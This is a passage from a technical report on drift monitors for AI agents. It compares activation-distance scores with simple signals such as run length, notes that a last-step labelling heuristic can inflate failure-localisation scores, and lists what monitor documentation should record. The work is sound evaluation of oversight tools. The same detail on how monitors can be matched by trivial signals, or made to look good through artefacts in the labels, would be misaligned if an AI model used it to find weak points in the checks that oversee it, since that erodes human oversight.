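The activation distance did best, and its advantages over transcript length and the text embedding were statistically significant in tests planned in advance. There was no planned test against the number of steps, the strongest simple baseline, and the 95% intervals overlap (0.708 to 0.857 for activations, 0.652 to 0.777 for steps). On airline runs, the number of steps worked almost as well as the activation distance.

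Part of the activation score's success may come from run length, because a run with more steps has more chances to produce one very high distance. Averaging over steps instead of taking the maximum lowered the AUROC from 0.810 to 0.651 in one smaller set of runs, but only from 0.781 to 0.762 in another. In the main test, controlling for transcript length lowered the AUROC from 0.787 to 0.679, which is still better than chance.

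The results were also mixed when agents solved math problems and answered questions about financial tables. In seven tests, activation distance beat transcript length four times, tied once and lost twice. Its worst loss was with Llama 3.1 8B on school math problems, where it scored 0.65 and transcript length scored 0.76.

A baseline can look weak or strong depending on how the test data were made. When Naagarajan and Streif replaced the model that simulated the customer, the AUROC of the text embedding fell from 0.805 to 0.547, while that of the activation distance rose slightly, from 0.781 to 0.810.

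Simple rules did even better at a second task, which was to name the step where a run went wrong. On retail runs, always naming the last step was right 96% of the time, compared with 12% for naming the step with the largest activation distance. Only about 2% of retail failures had a step that provably made success impossible. For the rest, the label marks the point where the agent gave up, which is usually the end. The 96% reflects how the researchers assigned the labels, so a monitor could score 90% on this task without using any information about failures.

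### The rule for cheap signals

A drift score is worth running only if it detects shifts that simpler signals miss. The obvious ones are output confidence, input length and, for agents, the number of steps. These signals need almost no compute, and people can easily understand why they raised an alarm.

The operator should compare the monitor with simple signals, such as run length, on the same inputs, at the same false alarm rate and within each group. The operator must also decide before the test whether high or low values of a simple signal count as a warning, because the direction can differ between tasks. Failed airline runs were longer than successful ones, while failed retail runs were slightly shorter. For language models, the comparison should include prompts matched for length.

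A drift score can outperform each simpler check and still add little if it flags the same inputs. Suppose a length check with a 5% false alarm rate detects 60 of 100 shifted prompts. The operator can set the length check and the drift score to false alarm rates of 2.5% each, which keeps the combined rate at or below 5%. If the two together detect 62 prompts, the drift score adds almost nothing, but if they detect 85, it's probably worth using.

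### What the documentation should state

Someone who inherits the monitor needs to know what it was tested on and where it failed. The documentation should state:

- the source of the calibration inputs and the dates they cover
- the groups and kinds of input left out, and any inputs removed during cleaning
- the number of calibration inputs, and how many separate users or conversations they came from
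- the versions of the network and the monitor, with the frozen threshold
- the target false alarm rate and the measured rate, overall and by group, with the range across redrawn calibration sets
- the shifts tested, with the number of inputs and the detection rate for each
- the shifts the monitor missed, and those that a cheaper signal detected equally well
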